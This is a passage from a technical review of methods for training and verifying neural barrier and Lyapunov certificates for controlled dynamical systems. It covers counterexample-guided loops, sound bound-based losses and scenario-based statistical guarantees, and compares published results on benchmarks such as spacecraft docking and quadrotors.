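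A single counterexample gives the learner little information, and finding another means solving the query again. Peruffo and colleagues therefore sample random points around the first counterexample and move each one along the gradient towards a larger violation. Because the Lie-derivative condition is the slowest to check, the verifier skips it whenever it has already found a violation on the initial or unsafe set.

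On a three-dimensional obstacle problem, the loop needed 500 initial samples and 20 seconds of training, while a 2020 method by Zhao, Zeng and others needed about 2.1 million samples and 53 minutes. The 2020 method trains a barrier network on a large uniform sample, verifies it once at the end and starts again on the same data if the check fails. But the loop solved the problem in its first round, before any counterexample could help, so the gain must come from the loss, the network and the smaller sample. A hybrid system gives better evidence for counterexamples, since it took between one and ten rounds across 100 runs. The largest example had eight state variables and took under three minutes, but its barrier network had only two neurons with linear activations, so the certificate was just a linear function plus a constant.

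The query that Peruffo and colleagues give the solver also has a gap. The solver searches for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0, so passing the check establishes only the relaxed inequality Ḃ ≤ 0, which the cubic example showed to be insufficient on its own. Replacing > with ≥ in the query fixes this. Because the loop relies on the verifier for the whole proof, a mistake in the query carries over to the guarantee.

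### Fossil

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) turned the loop into a general software tool. The first version of Fossil searched only for Lyapunov and barrier functions. Version 2.0 also trains a neural controller and covers seven properties, including reaching a goal while avoiding the unsafe set. To add another type of certificate, a user supplies code for a sampled loss and for the negated conditions given to the solver. Neither requires a new theory of training, and this flexibility is one of the best arguments for the approach.

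The controller has a separate loss term, which rewards velocities that point back towards the origin. This term doesn't depend on the certificate, so it doesn't help when an unsafe region lies between the state and the origin. Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times and allowed 25 rounds for most properties. For a system with three state variables and one input, Fossil 2.0 found a controller and a barrier certificate in nine runs, in 12 seconds on average. It succeeded in all ten runs on a discrete-time system with two state variables. Each controller had fewer than ten hidden neurons.

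Success depends heavily on the choice of network. In *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Fossil 2.0 an hour on each of seven safety problems that had no controller to train. They used a single hidden layer and tried five activation functions. On Prajna's saddle-point system with extra obstacles, Fossil failed with all five. But Edwards and colleagues used two hidden layers of ten neurons on their version of this benchmark, and report that all ten runs succeeded, in 29 seconds on average.

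### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tried the loop on a harder joint problem, in which one spacecraft has to dock with another at the origin. The state has two position and two velocity variables. The thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from the target.

They first trained seven controllers by reinforcement learning alone, without any certificate, and simulated each 4,000 times from random positions up to 10 metres away along each axis.

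| Neurons per hidden layer | Safe runs (%) | Runs that docked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 8, 8 | 11 | 100 |
| 16, 16 | 30 | 100 |
| 32, 32 | 5 | 100 |
| 64, 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100 | 99 |
| 200, 200 | 92 | 100 |

All but the smallest controller learned to dock almost every time, but neither size nor docking success predicted how safe a controller would be. The safety rate rose from 5% to 100% when the layers grew from 32 to 64 neurons, then fell to 92% for the widest network.

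Docking the spacecraft took at least 50 steps on average, so a verifier that followed whole trajectories would have to handle about 50 copies of the controller at once. A reach-while-avoid certificate, which proves that the spacecraft arrives and stays safe, only has to be checked over one step. Mandal and colleagues checked it with Marabou, a verifier that can decide such questions exactly for piecewise linear networks. The problem suits Marabou because the spacecraft's motion over one step is linear in the state and the thrust. They used ReLU networks, with two layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two of 30 for the certificate, and replaced the curved speed limit with a slightly stricter piecewise linear one.

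Each round of their loop trains both networks until the sampled loss is zero and then calls Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the program samples several states nearby, so that training corrects the neighbourhood and doesn't overfit to one point. Retraining uses a learning rate 50 times smaller than the first round's.

Even so, plain certificates almost always failed, so Mandal and colleagues introduced a technique they call filtering. Since the goal and unsafe sets are known in advance, the network doesn't have to learn the value of V there. A few lines of code around the network set V = −10 on the goal set and V = 1.2 on the unsafe set, with thresholds β = 1 and α = 1.00001. The condition on the unsafe set then holds automatically, and the decrease condition becomes easier to satisfy. Without filtering, a network with random weights may give some goal states a high value, so that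 a step into the goal set increases V. With filtering, any step into the goal set from outside counts as a decrease, whatever the network's output.

The filtered function V is discontinuous at the edges of the two sets. This is harmless in discrete time, where the conditions compare only values of V, but a continuous-time certificate needs a gradient at those edges.

Mandal and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on five starting regions. Region [−*a*, *a*] contains all positions within *a* metres of the target along each axis, with the spacecraft at rest. Each kind had five runs per region and 12 hours per run.

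| Starting region (m) | Plain certificates | Filtered certificates | Average time of successful filtered runs (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 |
| [−2, 2] | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 |
| [−3, 3] | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 |
| [−4, 4] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | |
| [−5, 5] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | |

Filtering raised the number of successful runs from one in 25 to 12 in 25. These regions are small, however, compared with the original benchmark, which starts the spacecraft 150 metres away. Chaining several certificates together extends the range. Every successful filtered run finished within 2.7 hours, and the failed ones continued for more than nine further hours without finding a certificate, so it seems unlikely that they were just a little slow.

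### Why the loop may never end

The main objection to the loop is that it may run forever even when a certificate exists, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the closed-loop system be ẋ = −x, with domain 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, initial set x ≤ 1 and unsafe set x ≥ 2. Let the candidate certificate be B(x) = x − a, where a is the only weight. At the zero level x = a, the Lie derivative is −a, negative for any positive a. So B is a certificate exactly when 1 ≤ a < 2.

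Suppose the only sample from the initial set is x = 0.5 and training starts with a small value of a. The penalty ReLU(x − a) raises a to 0.5 and then becomes zero. The verifier may return any state between 0.5 and 1. If it always returns the midpoint between a and 1, the first counterexample is 0.75, training raises a to 0.75, the next counterexample is 0.875, and so on. Each round halves the remaining error, but a never reaches 1.

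Here a small margin solves the problem. If training requires B(x) ≤ −0.01 at the samples, *a* overshoots each counterexample by 0.01 and passes 1 after five of them. The loop would also end at once if the verifier returned the worst violation, at x = 1. In a network with thousands of weights, neither remedy guarantees success. Retraining changes B everywhere, including in regions that had no violations. Keeping old counterexamples in the data fixes those exact states, provided the loss returns to zero, but a violation can reappear a tiny distance away. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) raises the general objection that nothing ensures an updated certificate is closer to a valid one than its predecessor.

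Peruffo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim completeness for the loop, and Edwards and colleagues count a run as failed when it reaches the limit on rounds. Zhang and colleagues stop using dReal after a set number of rounds, such as ten, and instead try to bound how much the function can change between samples. This test was consistently slower than dReal in their experiments.

The initial weights for retraining also matter. Networks that continue from their previous weights as the data set grows often do worse at new states than networks trained from scratch. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues shrink all the weights towards zero and add random noise after each failed round.

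### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Their main answer to the objection is to stop retraining the whole network. After a failed check, they freeze every layer of the barrier network except the last and adjust that one by a method that must end. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs from the last hidden layer. Then

B(x) = c · φ(x) + b,

where c and b are the weights and bias of the last layer. In discrete time, with closed loop x⁺ = F(x), they require B(F(x)) ≤ γB(x) for a fixed γ ≥ 0 at every state in the domain. Substituting the formula for B gives

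c · (φ(F(x)) − γφ(x)) + (1 − γ)b ≤ 0.

At any one state x, φ(x) and φ(F(x)) are lists of numbers, so the inequality is linear in c and b, even if it is complicated as a function of x. The conditions B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set and B(x) > 0 on the unsafe set are also linear in c and b. Each state therefore restricts the weights to one side of a plane. The weights that satisfy all these restrictions form a convex set, so a weighted average of two valid choices is also valid.

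Because of linearity, each counterexample now supplies a plane that separates the current weights from every valid choice. The learner can permanently discard the side containing the current weights without losing a solution. Each new candidate must satisfy all the inequalities collected so far, so a fix can no longer undo an earlier one.

The learner still has to choose its candidates well. In the one-dimensional example, it always took the smallest permitted a, at the edge of the remaining range, so each counterexample removed little of that range. Chen and colleagues choose the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its margins to all the inequalities. With one sample at 0.5 in the initial set and one at 2 in the unsafe set, the remaining range is 0.5 to 2, and its centre, a = 1.25, is a valid certificate on the first attempt. *Learning Lyapunov Functions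 for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) had already used such cuts to find Lyapunov functions for a given neural controller, also with guaranteed termination.

The termination theorem assumes that the set of valid weights contains a ball of some radius ε > 0. If the last layer has N weights and biases, the method finds a valid choice after at most a constant times N²/ε² rounds. In one experiment N is 55, so N²/ε² is about 30 million when ε = 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the search ends within a useful time.

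The guarantee also depends on the frozen layers. If no last layer works with them, the learner's inequalities may contradict each other, and the program then returns to retraining the whole network. This outer loop is not guaranteed to end. Convexity also requires the inequality to hold throughout the domain, which is stricter than requiring it only where B ≤ 0. Under the weaker requirement, the set of relevant states would change with c and b, and the argument above would fail. To offset some of this strictness, Chen and colleagues train several barrier functions at once and let the bound on each one's next value depend on the current values of all of them. This admits more certificates and keeps the problem convex.

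They tested the method on a double integrator (a mass whose acceleration is the input) and on a quadrotor with six state variables, each with a ReLU controller trained in advance. One verifier used mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU's on/off state with a 0-or-1 variable. The other was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Each run had a two-hour limit.

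| System | Verifier | Successes with fine-tuning | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer programming | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer programming | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning helped in three of the four settings, most clearly for the quadrotor with α,β-CROWN. Each setting had only eight runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. Even with fine-tuning, three or four of the eight runs failed on a system with only two state variables, so the guarantee does not make the method reliable within two hours.

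### When the controller has to change

The argument for termination needs a fixed controller. The closed loop is F(x) = f(x, π(x)), so a change in the controller's weights passes through the dynamics and then all the frozen layers of φ, and the inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns. Rewriting the networks can't restore convexity in general, because the safe controllers may not form a convex set. For example, one controller may steer a car to the left of an obstacle and another to the right. Both may have certificates, but the average of their commands can drive the car into the obstacle. A plane that cuts away a bad controller may therefore also cut away good ones.

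With last-layer fine-tuning, the engineer again has to certify a finished controller, which may have no certificate. For some systems, Ḃ is also linear in the weights of the controller's last layer when B is fixed. This holds if the dynamics are linear in the input and the actuator is not saturated. Cutting planes could then adjust the last layers of the certificate and the controller in turn. But this alternation could get stuck at a pair that can be repaired only by changing both layers at once, as can Prajna's alternating search for polynomial certificates.

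The methods that do train the controller in the loop, from Chang and colleagues to Mandal and colleagues, are not guaranteed to terminate. A practical remedy is to run several loops from different random weights. Filtered certificates for [−3, 3] succeeded in two of five runs. If the true chance is 40% per run, five independent runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one certificate. Restarts did not help with the two larger regions, where all ten filtered runs failed.

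## The case for a training loss that is itself a proof

The counterexample-guided loop trains on single states, but the verifier has to prove the barrier conditions over whole regions. Networks can therefore satisfy every training sample and still be very slow to verify. A sound loss instead uses guaranteed bounds over cells, which are small regions that together cover the states to which a condition applies. If the loss reaches zero, the barrier conditions hold at all of those states, and the certificate needs no separate check.

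### From a penalty at a state to a penalty over a cell

For each cell q, bound propagation gives a lower bound L(q) and an upper bound U(q) on B(x) that hold for every x in q. It also gives an upper bound D(q) on the Lie derivative. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, turn these bounds into one penalty for each condition of the strict barrier theorem:

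- ReLU(U(q)) for the cells that cover the initial set,
- ReLU(ε − L(q)) for the cells that cover the unsafe set,
- ReLU(D(q) + ε) for cells that together contain every state with B = 0.

Here ε is a small positive margin, and the loss is the sum of all the penalties. No penalty is negative, so if the loss is zero, every penalty is zero. Every initial state x then lies in a cell with U(q) ≤ 0, so B(x) ≤ 0. Every unsafe state has B(x) ≥ L(q) ≥ ε > 0. Every state on the zero level lies in a cell of the third group, where Ḃ(x) ≤ D(q) ≤ −ε < 0. These are the three conditions of the theorem, so B is a barrier certificate regardless of how training found the weights.

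With a sampled loss, the parameter a in the earlier candidate B(x) = x − a could approach 1 forever without reaching it. The sound penalty instead uses the upper bound on B over the whole initial set 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which is 1 − a, so the penalty is ReLU(1 − a). Its slope stays at −1 until a reaches 1, so gradient descent with a fixed step gets there after finitely many updates.

Gradient descent can optimize the bounds because each step of bound propagation is differentiable. In joint training, D(q) depends on the controller's weights through the dynamics, so gradient descent can also correct the controller.

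### Why training on bounds makes a proof easier

For the earlier system ẋ = x + u, with u = −kx and B = x² − 1, training on the single sample x = 1 stopped at k = 1.2. B is a valid certificate for this value of k.

Suppose a verifier checks the cell 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 with plain interval arithmetic, which treats x and u as unrelated. On this cell, u lies between −1.32 and −1.08, so the computed range for x + u is −0.42 to 0.02. Multiplying by 2x gives an upper bound on Ḃ of 2.2 × 0.02 = 0.044, so the proof fails.

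A sound loss would still be positive at this point. The bound is 2.2(1.1 − 0.9k), which has slope −1.98 in k, so one more update with step size 0.1 raises k to about 1.4. The upper bound on Ḃ is then −0.28, and the proof succeeds. Training has produced a controller that this bounding method can verify.

The example also shows a drawback of doing so. The controller with k = 1.2 was already safe, and the larger gain needs a stronger input, which a real actuator may be unable to deliver. Tighter bounds would make the change unnecessary. The narrower cell 0.95 ≤ x ≤ 1.05 gives an upper bound of −0.17 for k = 1.2. Linear bounds, which preserve the relation between x and u, prove the condition for any k above 1.

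### Following a zero level that moves

The third penalty needs cells that contain the whole zero level of B, and every update of the weights moves that level. Kranzlmüller and colleagues therefore compute a new enclosure in each training step. They describe cells by zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with each β_j between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g_j set the shape. A box is a simple zonotope. A linear layer of a network maps one zonotope exactly onto another. For a nonlinear layer, the program adds further vectors that cover the approximation error.

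The coefficients β_j that describe the input cell carry over to the output, so over one cell B is a linear function of these coefficients plus an error of at most a known e. Suppose a cell has a single coefficient β and B = 0.2 + 0.5β, with an error of at most 0.1. Then B can be zero only if β is between −0.6 and −0.2, and the program discards the other four fifths of the cell. It then splits what remains, repeats the calculation, and drops any cell in which B cannot be zero.

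With this enclosure, training can no longer lower the loss by moving the zero level into a gap between samples. Removing the zero level from the domain does not help either, because B would then have one sign everywhere and violate the condition on the initial set or the unsafe set.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues certify systems with fixed dynamics and train no controller. On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, their sound loss reached zero in all ten runs of each. Fossil, the counterexample-guided tool, succeeded in every run on ten of the benchmarks and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. The sound loss was faster on nine benchmarks, even though Fossil ran on a more powerful computer. The largest gain was on a linear system with eight state variables, where the sound loss took 1.0 seconds and Fossil took 47.7 seconds. But on a two-dimensional system with exponential and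 sine terms, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and the sound loss took 19 seconds.

We can learn little about large neural certificates from these results. In eight of the 13 benchmarks, including every one with more than three state variables, the network for B was a single linear layer. B was then a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient was constant, its zero level set was flat, and its bounds were easy to compute.

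In an ablation study, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three kinds of barrier function on three of the systems. They also varied how finely the program splits the zero level, using four settings with ten runs each and at most 10,000 training passes. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four settings.

| Dynamics | State variables | Linear function | One hidden layer (8 neurons) | Two hidden layers (5 neurons each) |
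|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 100% | 40% to 90% | 30% to 50% |
| Polynomial | 3 | 20% to 60% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 80% |
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 0% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 90% |

Harder dynamics needed deeper networks, but deeper networks often failed to reach zero loss. The system in the first row has a linear certificate, which a deeper network can approximate closely, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the failures. Either the bounds were too loose or gradient descent got stuck.

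Finer splitting often helped. With a second round of splitting, the network with one hidden layer went from no successes to ten out of ten on the polynomial system. But the computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of cells on the zero level. On the linear system, the linear function reached zero loss in about a second at every setting, while successful runs with two hidden layers averaged between 99 and 440 seconds.

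### Joint training for systems with random noise

*Training with Hard Constraints* uses a sound loss to train a controller and a certificate together. The systems are stochastic differential equations, in which random noise continuously disturbs the state. If the noise can push the state anywhere, no controller can guarantee safety with certainty, so the aim is a guaranteed probability of reaching a goal set before the unsafe set.

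Let f be the closed-loop velocity without noise, and let the matrix g(x) scale the noise. The expected rate of change of a function V is

𝒢V(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) + ½ Σᵢⱼ [g(x)g(x)ᵀ]ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The first term is the Lie derivative. The second accounts for curvature. Equal random steps to the left and right leave the average of a linear function unchanged, but they raise the average of a function that curves upwards. The certificate has to satisfy four conditions for some β > 1:

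1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain,
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the initial set,
3. V(x) ≥ β for every x in the unsafe set,
4. 𝒢V(x) < 0 for every x in the domain outside the interiors of the goal and unsafe sets.

From any initial state, the system then reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/β. V falls on average until the system enters one of the two sets. The system must eventually enter one, because otherwise the average of V would become negative. Let p be the probability that it enters the unsafe set first. The average of V on entry is at most 1, because V has fallen on average since the start. It is also at least pβ, because V is at least β on the unsafe set and never negative, so p ≤ 1/β. A guarantee of 0.95 requires β = 20.

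For example, add noise of strength 0.1 to the closed loop ẋ = −x, with initial set |x| ≤ 1/2, goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe set 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3. The function V = 4x² is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 16 on the unsafe set. Its expected rate of change is

𝒢V = 8x · (−x) + ½ · 0.01 · 8 = 0.04 − 8x²,

which is at most −0.04 outside the goal. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 15/16. Close to zero, 𝒢V is positive, because the noise keeps pushing the state away from the minimum of V. The goal set has to be wide enough to contain that region.

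The loss has one penalty per condition, again computed from bounds instead of values. Bounding 𝒢V requires second derivatives, which rules out ReLU certificates. The method uses sigmoid networks, writes their first and second derivatives as one large network, and applies interval bounds to that network. All four conditions concern regions that stay fixed during training, so the program can keep its cells from one update to the next and does not have to track a moving zero level.

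Training starts with coarse cells. At regular intervals, the program ranks the cells by their penalties and splits only the worst ones, since splitting every unproved cell would soon use up the memory. It also merges neighbouring cells whose bounds satisfy a condition by a set margin. Hardly any cells merge if the margin is too large, but if it is too small, the program merges cells that barely passed, and the looser bounds on the merged cell can make the loss jump back up. When the loss for one region stops falling before it reaches zero, the user gives that region more cells and restarts training. The user can also train both networks on samples first, or begin with a low probability threshold and raise it in steps.

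With these measures, the loss reached zero on all four joint problems at a threshold of 0.95. Each certificate had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| System | State variables | Controller | Cells | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | 8 hidden neurons | 3,944 | 291 |
| Linear system with noise proportional to the state | 2 | 16 hidden neurons | 1,681 | 342 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | linear feedback | 68,502 | 14,176 |
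| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 64 hidden neurons | 167,411 | 82,071 |

The aircraft has to pass from near-hover to forward flight, a much more realistic task than most in this field. Training for this task took almost 23 hours. The Lorenz system is chaotic without control, but its neural controller is only a single linear layer. In simulation, every run of all four systems reached the goal safely.

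None of these runs shows that a sound loss beats counterexamples for joint training, because no earlier method handled the same noisy problems with neural controllers. For given controllers, the sound loss was compared with a 2025 method by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina that trains on samples and then verifies. On a two-dimensional linear system with noise, the sound loss finished with 607 cells and the other method with 92,911, as one would expect if training on bounds produces functions that are easy to bound. Using fewer cells does not always save time. For a pendulum, the sound loss used about a fifth as many cells but took 423 seconds, while the other method took 129.

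### What finer cells can fix

*Training with Hard Constraints* also proves that, for a fixed network that strictly satisfies all four conditions, the loss tends to zero as the domain is divided into ever smaller cells. This holds if the bounds are guaranteed and approach the true values as the cells shrink.

In the proof, every strict inequality holds with some margin m > 0, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its extreme values. If the cells are small enough that the bounds are off by less than m/2, and the tolerance in the loss is also below m/2, every penalty is zero. In the one-dimensional barrier example, interval arithmetic can prove the barrier condition for k = 1.2 on any cell whose upper end is less than 1.2 times its lower end. For k = 1.02, the ratio must be below 1.02, so the cells have to be about ten times narrower. For k = 1, Ḃ is exactly zero,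 and interval arithmetic fails however small the cells are.

The theorem thus guarantees that the bounds will be tight enough to verify a strictly valid certificate once all the cells are small enough. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a certificate or that one exists for the chosen number of neurons, and it doesn't give the number of cells the proof will need. It also assumes that the weights stay fixed while all the cells shrink, whereas during training the weights keep changing and the program splits some cells and merges others. A run can therefore reach its time limit with a positive loss, which doesn't show whether the networks violate the certificate conditions or the cells are too large.

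A better formula for the bound can sometimes replace a large number of cells. In *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance that proves trajectories converge towards one another. Bounding the usual matrix inequality directly was too conservative, so they bound a different matrix function and check the corners of the resulting range, which proves the condition for a whole box of states at once. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, training took less than ten minutes after compilation. This is a stability certificate, so the result does not establish that barrier functions can be trained as quickly.

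### Leaving the last cells to a verifier

A sound loss can be useful even if it never reaches zero. Shi and colleagues use one to train a controller with a Lyapunov function V in discrete time, then let a verifier finish the proof. They want to certify the region V < ρ inside a fixed box of states. For each state x with successor x⁺, they define the violation

min{ ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x⁺) },

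where κ is a required rate of decrease and e(x⁺) measures how far x⁺ lies outside the box. If V(x) ≥ ρ, the first quantity is at most zero and the state doesn't count. Otherwise the violation is zero only if V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. The minimum lets the certified region move during training without any search for its boundary. A proof of this condition also gives a barrier function, because B = V − ρ satisfies the discrete-time barrier inequality with α = κ throughout the region.

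Training penalises the upper bound of the violation on each of many boxes. After each pass, the program halves every box on which it could not prove the condition, along whichever axis gives the lowest loss. A second term, with a small weight, penalises the worst violation a gradient search finds in each box. This removes real counterexamples early, so the bounds are needed only for what is left. A third term rewards a larger region, since otherwise V could satisfy the condition by exceeding ρ almost everywhere.

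At the end of training, between 94.0% and 99.9993% of the boxes were proved, depending on the system. The verifier α,β-CROWN then split the rest further and completed the proof in every case. Shi and colleagues compared their results with those of a 2024 method by Yang, Dai and others, which trains on counterexamples and uses the same verifier. In the output-feedback problems, the controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings.

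| System | Training on counterexamples | Verification | Training on bounds | Verification | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 16.5 times |
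| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

This is the best available evidence that training on bounds makes networks easier to verify. Verification was faster on every system, even though each certified region was larger. But some of the computation had moved from verification to training. For the quadrotor with full state information, verification was about 80 times faster but training took 11 times as long, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. With output feedback, the total time fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

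The loss explains only part of these results. Shi and colleagues also started the verifier from the boxes left at the end of training, which saved it from repeating the earlier splits. Without those boxes, verifying the first quadrotor took 144 seconds instead of 49, and verifying the second was still unfinished after 12 hours. The region that grew 164-fold was tiny to begin with, and it still covers only about a thousandth of the box under study. V was a neural network only for the pendulum and path-tracking systems. For the quadrotors it was a quadratic function with trained coefficients, so those results test bounds on a neural controller but not on a neural certificate.

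### Using bounds to choose the samples

Bounds can also guide training without entering the loss. Wang and colleagues train a control barrier function on samples and run a bound-based verifier every 20 passes through the data. The verifier splits each cell it cannot prove until the pieces reach a minimum size. The centres of the cells that still fail become new training points, and the loop continues until the verifier proves every cell or 100 rounds have passed.

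They compared this with an SMT solver that supplied the counterexamples, using the same loss on a pendulum. The bound-based loop produced a verified network with 36 neurons in 1,214 seconds. The SMT loop ran out of rounds after 5,312 seconds without a proof, and 0.77% of test points still violated the barrier inequality. A single check took about as long with either verifier, 16 seconds with bounds and 15 with the SMT solver, but the bounds produced roughly 4,000 training points per check against the solver's 11. Generating one point took 0.004 seconds with bounds and 1.34 seconds with the solver.

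Many of those points may be the centres of cells with loose bounds rather than actual violations. If the sampled loss at such a centre is already zero, adding the point has no effect and the cell stays unproved. A sound loss would still have a nonzero gradient there. Wang and colleagues partly compensate by requiring the conditions to hold with a margin of 0.05 at each sample, but they note that this makes the safe region smaller.

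Depth was also a problem in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2023). The paper trained nine networks for the pendulum, with three, five or ten layers (counting input and output) and hidden layers of four, eight or 32 neurons. The verifier accepted only the three- and five-layer networks with at least eight neurons per hidden layer. Tighter bounds alone would not have made the ten-layer networks pass, because they failed to converge from the start of training, which Wang attributes to vanishing or exploding gradients.

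## The case for statistical guarantees and runtime checks

A counterexample-guided loop or a sound loss produces either a proof for every state in the domain or no guarantee. For some systems, such a proof is infeasible. A swarm of 1,024 drones with eight state variables each has 8,192 variables, and for many real machines nobody has exact equations to give to a verifier. A full proof covers only the model, so for such a machine a measured failure rate may be more useful. "At most one state in 10,000 violates the conditions" is a weaker statement than a certificate, but an engineer can weigh it against other risks, such as a failed sensor.

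### A linear program on random samples

*Training with Hard Constraints* also offers a statistical method for systems with more than about five state variables, the practical limit of its bound-based method. The paper keeps the same four conditions for systems with random noise, so a valid V still guarantees safe arrival with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where β is the smallest value V may take on the unsafe set.

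Ordinary training on samples first produces a controller and a function V, with no guarantee. The method then freezes the controller and every layer of V except the last, much as Chen and colleagues did when they fine-tuned barrier functions. Each sampled state again gives linear inequalities, now in β and the d last-layer weights, because the expected rate of change of V is linear in those weights too. The method draws N random states and solves a linear program to find the weights that satisfy all these inequalities with the largest β. Solvers can handle this even with a million samples.

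The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, the theory of replacing infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. If

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, a new random state violates the conditions with probability at most ε. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. For δ = 10⁻⁹, d = 20 and ε = 10⁻³, ln(1/δ) is about 20.7, so about 81,000 samples are enough whether the system has two state variables or 200. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds only about 14,000 samples, but halving ε doubles the total.

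A symmetry argument explains why only d matters. The program has d + 1 unknowns, and normally at most d + 1 of the samples determine its solution, so removing any other sample changes nothing. If one more state is drawn, it can violate the solution only if including it would have changed the solution, which would make it one of the determining samples. All N + 1 states come from the same distribution, so the chance of this is at most (d + 1)/(N + 1), or about 0.00026 in the example. This is an average over all possible sample sets. The formula gives enough samples to keep the violation probability below ε for all but a fraction δ of those sets.

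The earlier one-dimensional barrier shows how such a guarantee differs from a proof. With ẋ = −x and initial set 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, B(x) = x − a was a certificate exactly when 1 ≤ a < 2. Suppose the program samples the initial set uniformly and picks the smallest a with B ≤ 0 at every sample. Then a equals the largest sample, and the condition on the initial set fails between a and 1. This interval is longer than ε only if all N samples fall below 1 − ε, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, about 21,000 samples make this less likely than one in a billion. But a stays below 1 however many samples the program draws, so B never becomes a certificate.

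The largest test had ten state variables, noise proportional to the state, and the given linear controller u = −x. With a million samples, the program took 94 seconds on a single processor thread. It found a β corresponding to a 0.999994 probability of reaching the goal safely, with ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁹. (For the 64 last-layer weights, the formula above gives ε = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and a sharper version of the bound, with 1.58 in place of 2, gives the reported figure.) On the five-variable version of the system, the scenario method took 31 seconds, while the bound-based method took almost 32 hours.

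Optimising the last layer was essential. With the pre-trained weights fixed, the program had no solution for any of the six test systems, because at least one sample in each violated a condition. A single violation is enough to rule out a solution, so the result does not show how far the pre-trained functions were from being valid.

But like last-layer fine-tuning, the method cannot repair the controller, because changing the controller would make the constraints nonlinear. All six tests used controllers fixed in advance, so they do not show how the method performs after joint training.

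### How large a small violating set can be

The ten-variable result combines three probabilities, none of which bounds the chance that a trajectory fails. δ is the chance of an unlucky set of samples, and ε bounds the share of states that violate a condition. The third, 0.999994, is the chance of reaching the goal safely, but *Training with Hard Constraints* acknowledges that it holds only if the conditions are satisfied at every state, including those that ε allows to violate them.

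In ten dimensions, a set with a tiny volume can still be wide. A cube of side 0.40 inside the unit cube has volume 0.40¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴, but spans 40% of the range of every variable. Volume is also a poor measure of how often the system visits a region. A good controller steers trajectories from many starting states towards the same few states, so the system may spend most of its time in a region of negligible volume. If the violating set lies there, nearly every trajectory may enter it.

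The ten-variable test shows how much violation ε can allow. Its domain is a cube of side 200, with a goal cube of side 50 at the centre. The initial set fills only about 10⁻¹³ of the volume, so uniform sampling would miss it. The method therefore takes 10% of its samples from each of the initial, goal and unsafe sets and 70% from the rest of the domain, and ε is measured over this mixture. An ε of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ allows violations on about 0.019% of the volume outside the three sets. Those violations could fill a shell around the goal that extends out to a cube of side 84. Every trajectory starts outside that cube and would have to cross the shell to reach the goal. Nothing suggests that the trained function fails there, but the theorem does not rule it out.

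Simulation can estimate the chance of a failed trajectory directly, without a certificate. If that chance were above 0.001, 21,000 independent runs would all succeed with a probability of less than one in a billion, so 21,000 successful runs rule out a chance that high with the same confidence as above. But simulation covers only the simulated period and the chosen distribution of starting states, whereas a certificate valid at every state covers all time and every state in the initial set. A function that satisfies the conditions at only most states lacks this advantage, unless someone can show that trajectories avoid the remaining states.

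### Swarms of agents with learned barriers

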